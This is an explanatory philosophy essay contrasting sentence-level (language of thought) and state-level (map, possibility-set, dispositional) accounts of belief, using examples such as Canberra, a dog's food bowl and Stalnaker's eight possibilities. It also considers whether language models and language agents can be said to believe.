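# Sentence-level and state-level accounts of belief, and what they imply about language models

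## What separates believing a sentence from being in a belief state?

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. Belief need not involve conviction or reflection, and most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers roughly agree on this much, but they disagree about what a subject has to be like in order to believe something. On the sentence-level account, a subject believes something by accepting a sentence that means it, usually an inner sentence rather than one in English or German. On the state-level account, a subject believes something because of its overall condition, and no separate part of it has to mean the thing believed. The dispute was originally about people and animals. It now extends to language models, the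 systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they produce enormous numbers of sentences while their internal states are numbers that no one can simply read as sentences.

### Canberra, and a bowl of dog food

A woman who went to school in Perth believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. She would say so if asked, and she would correct a friend who said Sydney. A car's navigation system marks Canberra with a star on its map and gives a route there when a driver searches for the national capital. A chatbot answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. A fourth case is a dog that believes there is food in its bowl. The dog doesn't know English, but it trots to the kitchen when it hears a tin rattle and noses around when it finds the bowl empty.

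A sentence is a string of words that belongs to a language and follows its grammar. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra ist die Hauptstadt Australiens" are two sentences, but they express one proposition. A proposition, usually abbreviated by philosophers as *p*, is something true or false that differently worded sentences can express. Giulia Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, borrows the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's way of putting the difference, which is that sentences have a content, whereas propositions are contents. Because propositions do not belong to any language, people who speak different languages can share a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who might have expressed his belief as "La terra si muove" and who shared that belief with English speakers who say that the earth moves.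 Believing, doubting and hoping are propositional attitudes, or stances a subject can take toward a proposition. The woman from Perth believes that Canberra is the capital, while a visitor may only suspect it.

A state, unlike an event, is a condition something is in over a stretch of time. The woman still believes that Canberra is the capital while she is asleep, although she isn't thinking about Canberra. A disposition is a readiness to do something in certain circumstances, even if they never arise. Salt in a dry jar, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. Many philosophers think that believing is a dispositional state, but that alone doesn't settle which of the two accounts is right, since an inner sentence could give the woman her readiness to answer.

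### An item inside the believer, or a way the believer is

Written out, the sentence-level account has this form:

*S believes that p if and only if there is some sentence that means p, and S accepts it.*

The state-level account has a different one:

*S believes that p if and only if S, taken as a whole, is the way a believer that p is.*

The words "there is some sentence" commit the sentence-level theorist to an item that has its own meaning and to which the believer stands in some relation. Jerry Fodor, the account's main architect, held that this item is a physical thing in the head, a sentence in an inner "language of thought". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his formula is that a creature believes that *p* when it bears a certain computational relation to a mental representation that means that *p*. "Accepting" names that relation. Accepting a sentence takes more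 than having it in the head, since a person can entertain "Sydney is the capital" without believing it. The sentence also has to be ready for use in drawing conclusions and making plans.

State-level theorists describe belief in several ways. Some describe the believer's whole picture of the world as the set of possibilities it leaves open. Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, describes belief as a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia would be disposed to say "Canberra" in a quiz, to feel surprised by a globe that marks Sydney as the capital, and to conclude, on hearing that the Australian parliament sits in the capital, that it sits in Canberra.

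David Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, draws the contrast as one between a state a person is in and a state inside the person. He compares believing with owning. If Ingrid owns twenty books, anyone can count the books, but it makes no sense to ask whether she has twenty ownings or one big owning. In the same way, he argues, one can count the things a person believes but not her believings of them, and to ask how many times over she believes that a certain streetcar stops at Garden Avenue is like asking how many senses of humour Oliver Cromwell had, an example he takes from Anthony Kenny. The argument works well against anyone who thinks that the mere noun "belief" shows there to be little objects in the mind. Against Fodor it does less. If brains do store sentences, then a brain might store one of them twice, and the oddity of the question in ordinary English would be no reason to think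 otherwise. (Hunter is not a dispositionalist either. He thinks that believing something changes what reasons a person has to act on, and leaves the person's dispositions as they were.)

On the state-level account, belief does not depend on inner sentences, though the account does not deny that they exist. The Stanford entry on belief describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien of unknown constitution who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like a person who believes that a field goal is worth three points. Most people would say that he does believe it, even without knowing what is in his head. That is decent evidence about how we use the word "believe", but not about what is in our own heads. A sentence-level theorist can also reply that anything able to behave like Rudolfo would need inner representations.

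In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) allows that both sides could be describing the same person, whose stored representation "there's beer in the fridge" might explain her readiness to go to the fridge. They would still disagree about whether the representation or the readiness makes her a believer. He then presents representationalists with a dilemma. If they say that a representation is stored whenever someone has the right dispositions, they differ from dispositionalists only in vocabulary. If they say something definite about how the brain stores it, evidence could prove them wrong. The dilemma seems right, and it implies that the sentence-level account is worth testing only if an investigator could fail to find the stored representation in a subject that behaves just as a believer would.

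The navigation system contains representations, but not all of them are sentences. Representationalism, the view that beliefs are inner representations of some kind, is therefore broader than the sentence-level account. The star next to the name "Canberra" is almost a sentence. But the map also shows that Canberra lies south-west of Sydney, and it does so through the positions of the two cities, without a separate mark for that fact. Moving Canberra fifty kilometres north on the map changes its distance from every other town at once, whereas in a list of sentences someone would have to correct each line.

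Even so, few people would call the navigation system a believer, and theorists on both sides can explain why. For a representationalist, belief can require more than an item with the right meaning. Fred Dretske, a representationalist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that certain bacteria contain a representation, a tiny magnet whose function is to indicate the direction of water low in oxygen. He thought they still have no beliefs, because belief requires a network of such indicators, shaped partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded the question of how rich the network must be as largely a matter of terminology. A dispositionalist would say that the navigation system isn't a believer because it finds a route to Canberra but does almost nothing else that believers do.

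The dog has the dispositions, or many of them, so the state-level account can accommodate it easily. But a sentence-level theorist must either credit the dog with mental sentences in a language it never speaks or deny that it believes there is food in the bowl.

### What a report means, what makes it true, and how anyone finds out

Someone who asks whether a chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital may be asking what "believes that Canberra is the capital" means, what in the chatbot would make those words true, or how to find out whether they are true. The sentence-level and state-level accounts give competing answers to the second question. Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions and assuming the others are settled.

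"Sententialism" is a common name for the sentence-level account of belief, but it also names a theory about the meaning of belief reports, on which the words after "that" refer to a sentence and not to a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* introduces this theory through a puzzle from Gottlob Frege. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong, and Superman is Clark Kent, yet it sounds false that she believes that Clark Kent is strong. This makes sense if the report is about words as well as the man. In the simplest version, inspired by Rudolf Carnap, Lois "believes-true" the sentence "Superman is strong". Alonzo Church objected that if Lois spoke only German, she would have no relation to that English sentence, although the report would still be true of her. Carnap replied that she need only believe-true some sentence suitably related to it,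 which meant he had to explain the relation. Donald Davidson split the report in two, "Lois believes that. Superman is strong", where "that" points to the reporter's own utterance and Lois has a belief that matches it. Richard Larson and Peter Ludlow took belief reports to be about a sentence's grammatical tree with each word paired with what it stands for, so changing the name changes the tree even when the man is the same. Church also argued that if "Pierre believes 'Snow is white'" is translated into Italian with the quoted English left alone, an Italian hearer who speaks no English no longer learns what Pierre believes. Felappi answers that hearers cannot help understanding a quoted sentence if they speak its language, so the Italian hearer misses what Pierre believes because they don't know English, and the report still refers to the same thing.

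Even if belief reports relate people to sentences, it does not follow that there is a sentence in the believer, because the sentence in a report is the reporter's. W. V. Quine said that a mouse afraid of a cat "fears true" an English sentence, and he compared this to calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the comparison faulty, since the mouse still has to stand in some relation to the sentence, but Quine was not proposing that mice have English inside them. Weight is a clearer example, which Hunter uses to make a related point. "Sarah weighs 60 kilograms" mentions the number 60, but that does not mean there is a number inside Sarah. Sententialists also disagree about what believing a sentence amounts to. On one reading that Felappi records, it is just having a belief with the same content as the sentence, which a dispositionalist could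 consistently accept. The opposite theory, that reports relate people to propositions, does not rule out inner sentences either, since Fodor held that a person has an attitude to a proposition by way of an inner sentence. Philosophers have often tried to infer the nature of belief from the grammar of belief reports, but the Internet Encyclopedia entry names Noam Chomsky and Robert Matthews among those who reject the method.

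How to measure belief is a separate question. The obvious way to find out what the woman from Perth believes is to ask her. Saul Kripke's principle of disquotation supports this, since it says that anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. All three conditions matter. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had excellent reasons to say the opposite, and the dog cannot answer at all, so we have to watch what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat any single answer from a chatbot as a noisy measurement of an underlying degree of belief, which they estimate from the model's responses to many differently framed questions. They leave open what belief fundamentally is, much as a person can use a thermometer without a theory of heat. Interpretationists, who defend one version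 of the state-level account, see a closer connection between measurement and belief than that comparison suggests. They hold that a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour as roughly rational, so having a belief consists in a good enough fit across all the system's behaviour, of which a single answer would still be only a sample.

### How a chatbot comes to answer "Canberra"

A language model is a neural network, which means layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a number attached that sets its strength. These numbers are the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account of how such a network handles text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. As these lists pass through the layers, a mechanism called attention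 mixes into each one information from other tokens, so that "capital" after "Australia's" ends up with different numbers from "capital" in a sentence about banks. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. They differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over. At the end comes a probability for each token that might follow:

*P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)*

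A competent model gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The context is everything the network receives at a given step, including the user's question, any documents and the answer so far.

The weights get their values in two stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over text, often trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues text well but is bad at conversation. Given a question about Australia's capital, it may carry on with more quiz questions. In post-training, developers train it further on example prompts with suitable replies, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

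Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so believes nothing. The inference overlooks post-training, which optimises the network for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner are just as wary of inferring too much from good answers, since a model can get an answer right by using a superficial pattern in its training text. A chatbot's answer of "Canberra" is therefore compatible with both accounts.

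A sentence-level theorist can easily find the relevant sentences in *language agents*, which are programs built around a language model that keep a running memory in ordinary English and consult it before they act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis because a sentence in such a memory has a meaning and directly shapes what the agent does. As the paper puts it, "their language of thought is English!" It concedes that philosophers who tie belief closely to the workings of human psychology may not be persuaded. A more ordinary worry is that a sentence can be present, meaningful and causally active without the system accepting it. If a user pastes in a document that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the chatbot will use that sentence when it summarises the document but still answer "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital.

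Now suppose that the context contains only the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The answer, "Canberra", must then come from the weights and the activations they produce. A sentence-level theorist needs to find something there that means that Canberra is the capital and that the network uses as a believer uses an accepted sentence. A state-level theorist doesn't need to examine the network's internals, but needs much more than one correct reply. The model must also give Canberra when the question is in Indonesian, when a user wants to visit the national parliament, and when someone insists that the capital is Sydney.

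## What does it mean to say that believing is accepting a sentence?

The sentence-level account took its modern form in two 1978 papers, Hartry Field's *Mental Representation* and Jerry Fodor's *Propositional Attitudes*. It responds to a worry about the traditional view that belief relates a person directly to a proposition. Propositions are abstract, with no location or physical force, so it is hard to see how a brain's relation to one could affect what a person does. A sentence stored in the brain would be physical, so it could have effects. Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describes belief on this account as a three-place relation between a believer, a mental sentence and the proposition that the sentence expresses.

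### Two problems in place of one

The sentence-level formula sets two conditions for *S* to believe that *p*: *S* accepts a sentence *s*, and *s* means that *p*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses "believes\*" where this version has "accepts". The asterisk marks a technical relation whose exact nature psychologists have yet to discover.

Explaining "S accepts s" is a psychological problem, since a theorist has to say what goes on between a creature and a sentence inside it. Explaining "s means that p" is a semantic problem about why the sentence means that Canberra is the capital, and not that Sydney is, or nothing at all. Splitting the two problems spares the theorist from explaining each pairing of an attitude with a content separately. The woman from Perth could believe that Canberra is the capital, doubt it or hope for it, and the sentence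 would mean the same each time, so one theory of meaning serves for every attitude. Accepting is also the same relation whether the sentence is about Canberra or dog food.

Field and Fodor disagreed about the semantic part of the account, which explains how mental sentences get their meaning. Fodor held that a mental sentence means that *p* by expressing the proposition that *p*. Field gave mental sentences meanings without positing propositions or anything else for them to express. Some critics think that no explanation of their meaning can work, because it leads to a regress. If English sentences get their meaning from the thoughts behind them, and those thoughts are sentences too, then the thoughts seem to need further sentences to give them meaning. Laurence and Margolis reply that this would be fatal only if a language of thought were posited solely to explain the features of natural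 language that start the regress, and that it is posited for other reasons too. Mental sentences might get their meaning in some other way, for instance from their causal links with the things they are about.

The analysis so far does not require *s* to have a grammar. Replacing "sentence" with "representation" gives plain representationalism, which someone who thinks the mind uses maps could accept. Egan (1991) accordingly finds two claims in Fodor's thesis: that attitudes are relations to inner tokens that have meaning, and that those tokens have language-like structure. A token is a particular instance of a sentence, as this printed "Canberra" is one instance of the name. An argument for the first claim may not support the second.

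### The belief box

Philosophers who hold this view often say that an accepted sentence is in the believer's "belief box", a phrase they took from Stephen Schiffer. The box is a functional role, a pattern of typical causes and effects. Perception and inference put sentences into the box, where they serve as premises for further inferences and combine with desires to produce action. Suppose the dog has a mental sentence that means there is food in the bowl. The dog trots to the kitchen if the sentence plays the role of a belief, but whines at its owner if it plays the role of a desire. No part of the brain has to correspond to the box, just as coins can be in circulation without being in a particular place.

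In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich (1983) imagines a tiny screen inside his head to show how much a sentence's role matters. If the screen showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, no one would take those sentences for his beliefs. Even if it showed exactly what he believed, adding "there is an elephant in front of me" when an elephant appeared and deleting it when the elephant left, a surgeon might be able to remove the screen without changing anything he thought or did. The sentences would then be only a by-product of his beliefs. So Stich adds a device that scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta". To check that the device uses the sentence about Sven's nationality, one could cover that sentence and see whether the conclusion still appeared. If the sentences influenced his actions in the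 same way, Stich thinks we could safely conclude that beliefs are relations to inner sentences.

A person doesn't decide to accept a sentence in this sense, and may not be aware of accepting it. This makes it different from pragmatic acceptance, as when a scientist adopts a theory as a basis for research without thinking it is literally true.

### English in the head, or a language nobody speaks

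Philosophers disagree about which language the sentences are in. Gilbert Harman proposed that they are in the believer's own language, and Field tentatively agreed. If so, the woman from Perth stores an English sentence about Canberra, perhaps paired with a diagram of its grammar, and a visitor from Hamburg stores a German one. They share a belief because the two sentences mean the same thing. Fodor thought that both store a sentence of Mentalese, a single inner language common to the whole species. His main reason was that a child learning German has to guess what German words mean and test those guesses, and needs some medium in which to form them. He also concluded that all concepts are innate. Few people have accepted this, but Aydede points out that one can hold the language of thought hypothesis without it. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny proposed a compromise in which an innate and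 rather weak inner language gets the child started and the public language gradually takes over.

An account of belief can also appeal to public sentences without putting any in the head. On one such account, a person believes whatever she is disposed to assert or assent to. Stalnaker (1990), a critic of linguistic theories of thought, finds this more promising as a reading of belief reports than the idea that they describe inner sentences. In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, he tests it on imaginary Martians, each of whom hatches long after its only parent has died and never meets another Martian. They observe, calculate and run experiments, but have no use for communication and no disposition to assert anything. The account implies that they believe nothing, which is hard to accept.

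The dog raises a similar problem. If beliefs are relations to sentences of the believer's own language, dogs and babies have no beliefs. Harman's version has no obvious way to avoid this conclusion, and Stich says only that it is unclear how it should treat "beasts and babies". Fodor's version avoids it easily, because a creature that cannot talk could still have an inner code. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, gives chimpanzees as a possible case. Believers without speech are therefore no counterexample to Mentalese, but this does not show that dogs have mental sentences, and the best-established inner representations in animals are not obviously sentences. Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats find their way about with cognitive maps. There is now broad agreement that mammals navigate by representing the layout of their surroundings, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of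 Philosophy it is not evident that such maps contain predicates or anything that means "not" or "or". Animal navigation is therefore good evidence for representationalism but gives little support to the sentence-level account.

### Reasons to believe in mental sentences

Sentence-level theorists usually offer their account as the best explanation of various facts about thinking, not as part of what the word "belief" means. The account therefore has to explain those facts better than other accounts do.

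One such fact is that there seems to be no limit to the thoughts a person could have. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on, up to the limits of memory. A brain is finite, so it cannot store a separate state for each thought. But it could store a finite stock of mental words and some rules for combining them, and a rule that applies to its own results can produce an unlimited number of sentences. Philosophers call this feature of thought productivity. A sceptic can object that nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts, and that the unlimited supply is a convenient idealisation that needs no explanation.

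Systematicity avoids this objection because it concerns thoughts that people actually have. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but may not be able to think that whales are mammals. If the first thought is a sentence made of three mental words, the thinker already has everything needed for the second. If each thought were a separate state that shared no parts with the others, it would be a strange coincidence that the two abilities go together.

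This is a strong argument for parts that recombine, but a weaker one for grammar, because the parts of maps recombine too. A map that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river, and its elements can be repeated and rearranged to show indefinitely many things. But maps are poor at expressing logical relations. No map is the negation of another, and it is hard to imagine one showing that if the tenor is ill, either his understudy will sing or the theatre will refund the tickets. People often have thoughts like that, so logical complexity favours sentences over maps, though a mind might use both.

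Fodor gave most weight to inference. Suppose someone believes that Canberra is the capital and Sydney is the largest city, and concludes that Canberra is the capital. A machine can make this step by finding a sentence with "and" in the middle and copying the part to its left. It doesn't need to understand the sentence, and the same operation works on any two sentences joined by "and". This would explain why people who can reason this way about cities can also do so about whales. In a good logical system, rules that depend only on the shape of sentences lead from truths to truths, so a brain that followed such rules would reason sensibly even though each step was purely mechanical. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, proposes as a general condition on mental processes that they have access only to the formal properties of mental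 representations.

Another argument for the sentence-level account comes from how people explain actions. Aydede gives the example of a man who believes that drunk driving can kill and does not want to take the risk, so he forms a desire not to drink at the party, rather than a desire to eat chocolate ice cream. His belief and his original desire concern the same thing, and so does the new desire they produce. If the belief and the original desire are sentences that share a mental word, a mechanism can match them by that word, and the belief that caused the new desire is a separate item from the thousands of others he had that evening. The argument assumes that everyday explanations pick out separate inner causes. Many state-level theorists reject this assumption, which is known as propositional modularity.

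### Six marks of a language-like format

Anyone looking for mental sentences in a brain or any other system needs a definition of "language-like". In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) define it by six properties. These properties concern a representation's format, meaning how it is built, regardless of what it represents.

The first is *discrete constituents*. One can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave the other words as they were, but in a picture of a pink square the same patch represents both the colour and the shape. *Role-filler independence* means that a role stays the same whoever fills it, and a filler stays the same whatever role it fills. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both contain the lover's role, and "John" is the same name in both. Maps lack this independence, because moving a marker also changes what it represents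 about location. A format with *predicate–argument structure* can apply a predicate to an argument to produce a whole that is true or false, as in "John smokes". Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors stress that the structure must be in the representation itself. A single node in a very simple neural network could express the proposition that John smokes without having this structure.

*Logical operators* are separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", which let a system infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A", whatever A and B are. *Inferential promiscuity* means that the representations are automatically available for inference, without help from a spoken language. *Abstract conceptual content* is the ability to represent a bottle as a bottle without representing any particular shape or colour.

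Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that many, perhaps all, of these properties are not strictly necessary. They expect the properties to cluster, so that finding some makes the rest more likely, and a format can be more or less language-like. This makes the hypothesis easier to test piece by piece but harder to refute outright, since the absence of any one property is not decisive. They deliberately look for evidence where thought seems least like talk, in vision, in infants and animals, and in adults' quick intuitive judgements. This is a sensible way to argue for the format, but vision could use a sentence-like code in a creature whose beliefs did not. Supporting Field's and Fodor's account of *believing* therefore also requires showing that the representations that play the belief role have this format.

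### Zebras without overcoats

The woman from Perth has believed for years that zebras do not wear overcoats, although she has never considered the question. She probably has not stored a sentence about it. She also believes that the solar system has fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven, and so on without end. If each of these beliefs required a stored sentence, she would need more sentences than her brain could hold.

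The usual reply distinguishes stored beliefs from derived ones. She has stored a sentence that says there are eight planets, and she believes the rest in the sense that she could quickly derive them. The definition then becomes that someone believes that *p* if she accepts a sentence that means that *p* or could quickly derive one from sentences she accepts. How quickly is a matter of degree, as Field already saw. Aydede says he had always believed that lions don't eat with knives and forks and that 13,652 divided by 4 is 3,413, though neither had ever occurred to him. The first example seems right, but most people need a few moments to work out the second, and it is odd to say that they believed the answer before they had done so. There must be some limit, since people also fail to notice many consequences of what they believe. And in the case of the zebras, it isn't clear what the stored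 premise would be. Perhaps it is that wild animals do not wear clothes, but few people have considered that either.

Fodor's own reply was more drastic. He restricted the analysis to core cases, in which a belief actually plays a part in someone's reasoning or action, and summed it up in the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, the woman's belief about zebras needs a sentence only when she uses it, say to win an argument. This seems the better reply, because it replaces a doubtful definition with a definite claim about what happens when beliefs have effects. But the "if and only if" no longer holds for everything that people ordinarily call a belief. In the idle cases, the woman's readiness to agree is presumably what makes her a believer, as a dispositionalist would say.

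Daniel Dennett described a case that neither reply covers as neatly. The designer of a chess program said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no such instruction, and nothing from which one could quickly derive it. The habit emerged from the rest of its workings. Fodor answered that a system can follow a rule without consulting it, just as people draw valid inferences without consulting a logic textbook, and that only the rules a system consults have to be written down. That is true, and it explains how the program can play as it does, but it doesn't settle whether to say that the program, or a person with a similar habit, has the belief. If sentence-level theorists say yes whenever the behaviour fits the pattern, they again face the first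 half of Schwitzgebel's dilemma.

Stalnaker makes a related point about beliefs that people do use. Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. He says so without hesitation, and when he wants to travel to whichever of the two is nearer, he picks Liverpool. Suppose that he consults a mental map each time, and that nothing in his head has the structure of the English sentence. Surely he still believes it. A defender might say that Angus forms the right mental sentence when someone asks him the question, but Stalnaker sees no reason to think so. Angus has to represent the English words to understand them, but he can then consult the map for the answer. The example is a strong objection to reading everyday belief reports as claims about inner sentences. It is a much weaker objection to the scientific hypothesis that human brains store information in sentences, and Stalnaker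 himself allows that there may be good evidence that people store some of it that way.

### Can form come before meaning?

Fodor's account of inference requires mental sentences to have a form that guides inference regardless of what they mean. The philosopher Tim Crane objected that there is no syntax without semantics. He argued that nothing makes a brain state count as one mental word rather than another unless we already take its meaning into account.

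An example of Stich's shows why this is a problem. Suppose now that everyone has an inner screen, and all the screens appear to be in English. Otto, who speaks only German, has "It's raining" on his screen whenever snow is falling around him, and he opens his umbrella when the screen shows "It's snowing". His screen also shows "Rain is white" and "In the spring, the flowers need plenty of snow". To express the belief that goes with "It's raining", he says "Es schneit", German for "It's snowing". Clearly he believes that it is snowing when his screen shows "It's raining", so the shape of the inscription does not settle which sentence it is. Theorists could say that in Otto's code the shape "rain" is the word for snow, but if they may choose a new code for each person, they can make any shape count as any word, and then it means nothing to say that Otto has a particular sentence in his head.

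Something other than shape has to determine which mental state counts as which sentence. William Lycan, following Wilfrid Sellars, suggested inferential role. On this view, a state in Otto's head counts as the snow sentence if it plays roughly the same role among his other states as the snow sentence does among ours. Other philosophers hold that meaning helps determine which mental word a state is, and that mental processes are sensitive to meaning as well as form, without supposing that a little reader in the head interprets the symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the way a baseball's momentum affects whether a window breaks, although the window does not represent the momentum. This view is attractive because it lets meaning affect behavior. If only form did so, it would be hard to see why it matters to someone's walk to the grocery store that her intention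 was about the grocery store and not the post office. But proponents of this view must give up Fodor's explanation of how a mechanism that responds only to shapes can reason sensibly, and they have said comparatively little about what should replace it.

Crane's objection is compatible with the two-part analysis. The woman from Perth may still accept a sentence, and the sentence may still mean that Canberra is the capital, even if nobody could identify the sentence without knowing what it means. But the objection undermines the hope of solving the psychological problem before the semantic one. An investigator could not list the sentences in someone's head and then look up their meanings, because deciding which states are sentences, and which of them are the same sentence, already depends on what they are about and what the person does with them.

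## How can a whole state amount to a belief when no part of it says so?

Nobody can identify the sentences in a person's head without considering what she does and what her thoughts are about, so a theorist might start with the whole person and ask whether the sentences are needed. State-level theorists think they are not, and that the woman from Perth can believe that Canberra is the capital even if no part of her means just that. They disagree about what her overall state is. Some compare it to a map, some to a set of possibilities and some to a pattern of dispositions, while others think she believes whatever makes the best sense of her behaviour.

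### A map cut into pieces

The philosopher Frank Ramsey compared beliefs to a map by which we steer. In 1973 David Armstrong extended the comparison, treating each belief as a small part of one large map. David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, argued that a map has no such parts. A street map of Melbourne shows that the suburb of Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but any scrap of the map that shows this also shows something about the size and shape of the two suburbs, and perhaps that a street runs along the border. A hologram of the map is even harder to divide, because each piece still shows the general layout of the suburbs, though in less detail. Lewis thought that neural networks resembled holograms in this way.

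If the mind works like this, Lewis says, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural". A person has beliefs the way she has the blues or the mumps, and it makes no sense to ask for one of them. If the mind instead stores sentences, each belief is one sentence and the plural is genuine. Lewis doesn't claim to know that the mind works the first way, and he thinks our ordinary understanding of belief leaves the matter open.

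Someone could still define the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy as the state of having any mental map that shows this. Lewis allows the definition but denies that a belief in this sense can cause anything, because the definition lumps together a vast number of different maps. Elsewhere in the paper, Lewis makes fun of a similar explanation, that some meat cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. On this view, when a woman in Fitzroy walks east to get to Collingwood, her whole map explains the walk.

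Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, object that thoughts can be as specific as sentences. The sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" doesn't specify the size of either city. If understanding it means having a thought with the same content, then that thought doesn't specify size either, and no piece of a map could be that thought. Stalnaker would reject the premise about understanding, since his Angus can understand a question about Edinburgh and then answer it from a map. Margolis and Laurence also ask what on a map could correspond to a belief about someone else's belief, such as one about what Sam thinks Cathy told people about Dave's hopes. This question is much harder to answer. Elisabeth Camp, who worked out in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) how a creature might think with maps, argued that extra symbols let maps express more logic than one might expect, though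 still less than sentences can.

It is also hard to draw a vague map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sentence can report some lakes east of a mountain without giving their number or shape, whereas someone drawing a map has to put particular lakes in particular places. Lewis's central point holds despite these limits, because it doesn't depend on maps. It requires only some way of storing information in which the whole has a definite content and the parts don't divide that content into separate beliefs.

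### Eight possibilities and a dog

Stalnaker keeps the idea of one overall picture but does without the map. In *Inquiry* (1984), he models a total belief state as a set of possibilities, meaning complete ways things might be that the believer has not ruled out. This gives him a short definition:

*S believes that p if and only if p is true in every possibility that S's total belief state leaves open.*

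Suppose only three yes-or-no facts matter to the dog: whether there is food in its bowl, whether the back door is open, and whether its owner is home. Together they allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. The dog has smelled the food and heard its owner's voice, but it can't see the door.

| Possibility | Food in the bowl | Door open | Owner at home | Does the dog leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
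| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

Stalnaker identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true. The proposition that there is food in the bowl is the set containing possibilities 1 to 4. A proposition can include or omit each of the eight possibilities, so there are 2⁸ = 256 propositions in all. The dog believes every proposition that includes both 1 and 3. Such a proposition can include or omit each of the other six possibilities, so the dog believes 2⁶ = 64 propositions. For example, it believes that there is food in the bowl, that there is food in the bowl or the door is open, and that if the door is open the owner is at home. Another 64 propositions include neither 1 nor 3, and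 the dog believes that these are false. It has no view about the remaining 128. If it then sees that the door is shut, only possibility 3 remains, and the number of propositions it believes doubles to 128.

A machine with eight switches, one for each possibility, could be in the dog's state with switches 1 and 3 on and the rest off. No single switch means that there is food in the bowl. The machine has that information because switches 5 to 8 are *all* off. A machine that instead stored the two sentences "There is food in the bowl" and "The owner is at home" would leave open the same two possibilities, so it would be in the same total belief state. Stalnaker's definition therefore competes with Fodor's only as an account of what makes a subject a believer, not as a theory of how brains store information.

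Under this definition, the woman from Perth believes that wild zebras don't wear overcoats because she leaves open no possibility in which they do. We don't need to find a premise from which she would derive it. The definition also explains partial understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stalnaker's example of a small child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" and only gradually comes to understand it. At first she can rule out only some of the possibilities in which her father isn't a doctor, and she rules out more as she learns what doctors do. A theory on which she either has the sentence or lacks it describes the stages in between less naturally. The drawback of the definition is that it makes every subject logically omniscient, meaning that the subject believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

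A theory of belief has to explain why a state leaves open some possibilities and not others. Stalnaker appeals to both causes and effects. Roughly, the dog's state has its content because dogs normally get into it when there is food in the bowl, and because it leads to actions that would satisfy the dog's desires if there were food there. Lewis relies more on the causal role of the whole inner state and on the assumption that its owner is roughly rational. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls this the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows, meaning one that explains content first of all by what goes on inside the subject. Lewis also amends the idea that content is a matter of which possibilities are left open, because a person could know everything about how the world is laid out and still not know who in it she is, or what time it is now. He therefore takes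 the content of a belief to be a property that the believer ascribes to herself, such as being in a place where it is lunchtime.

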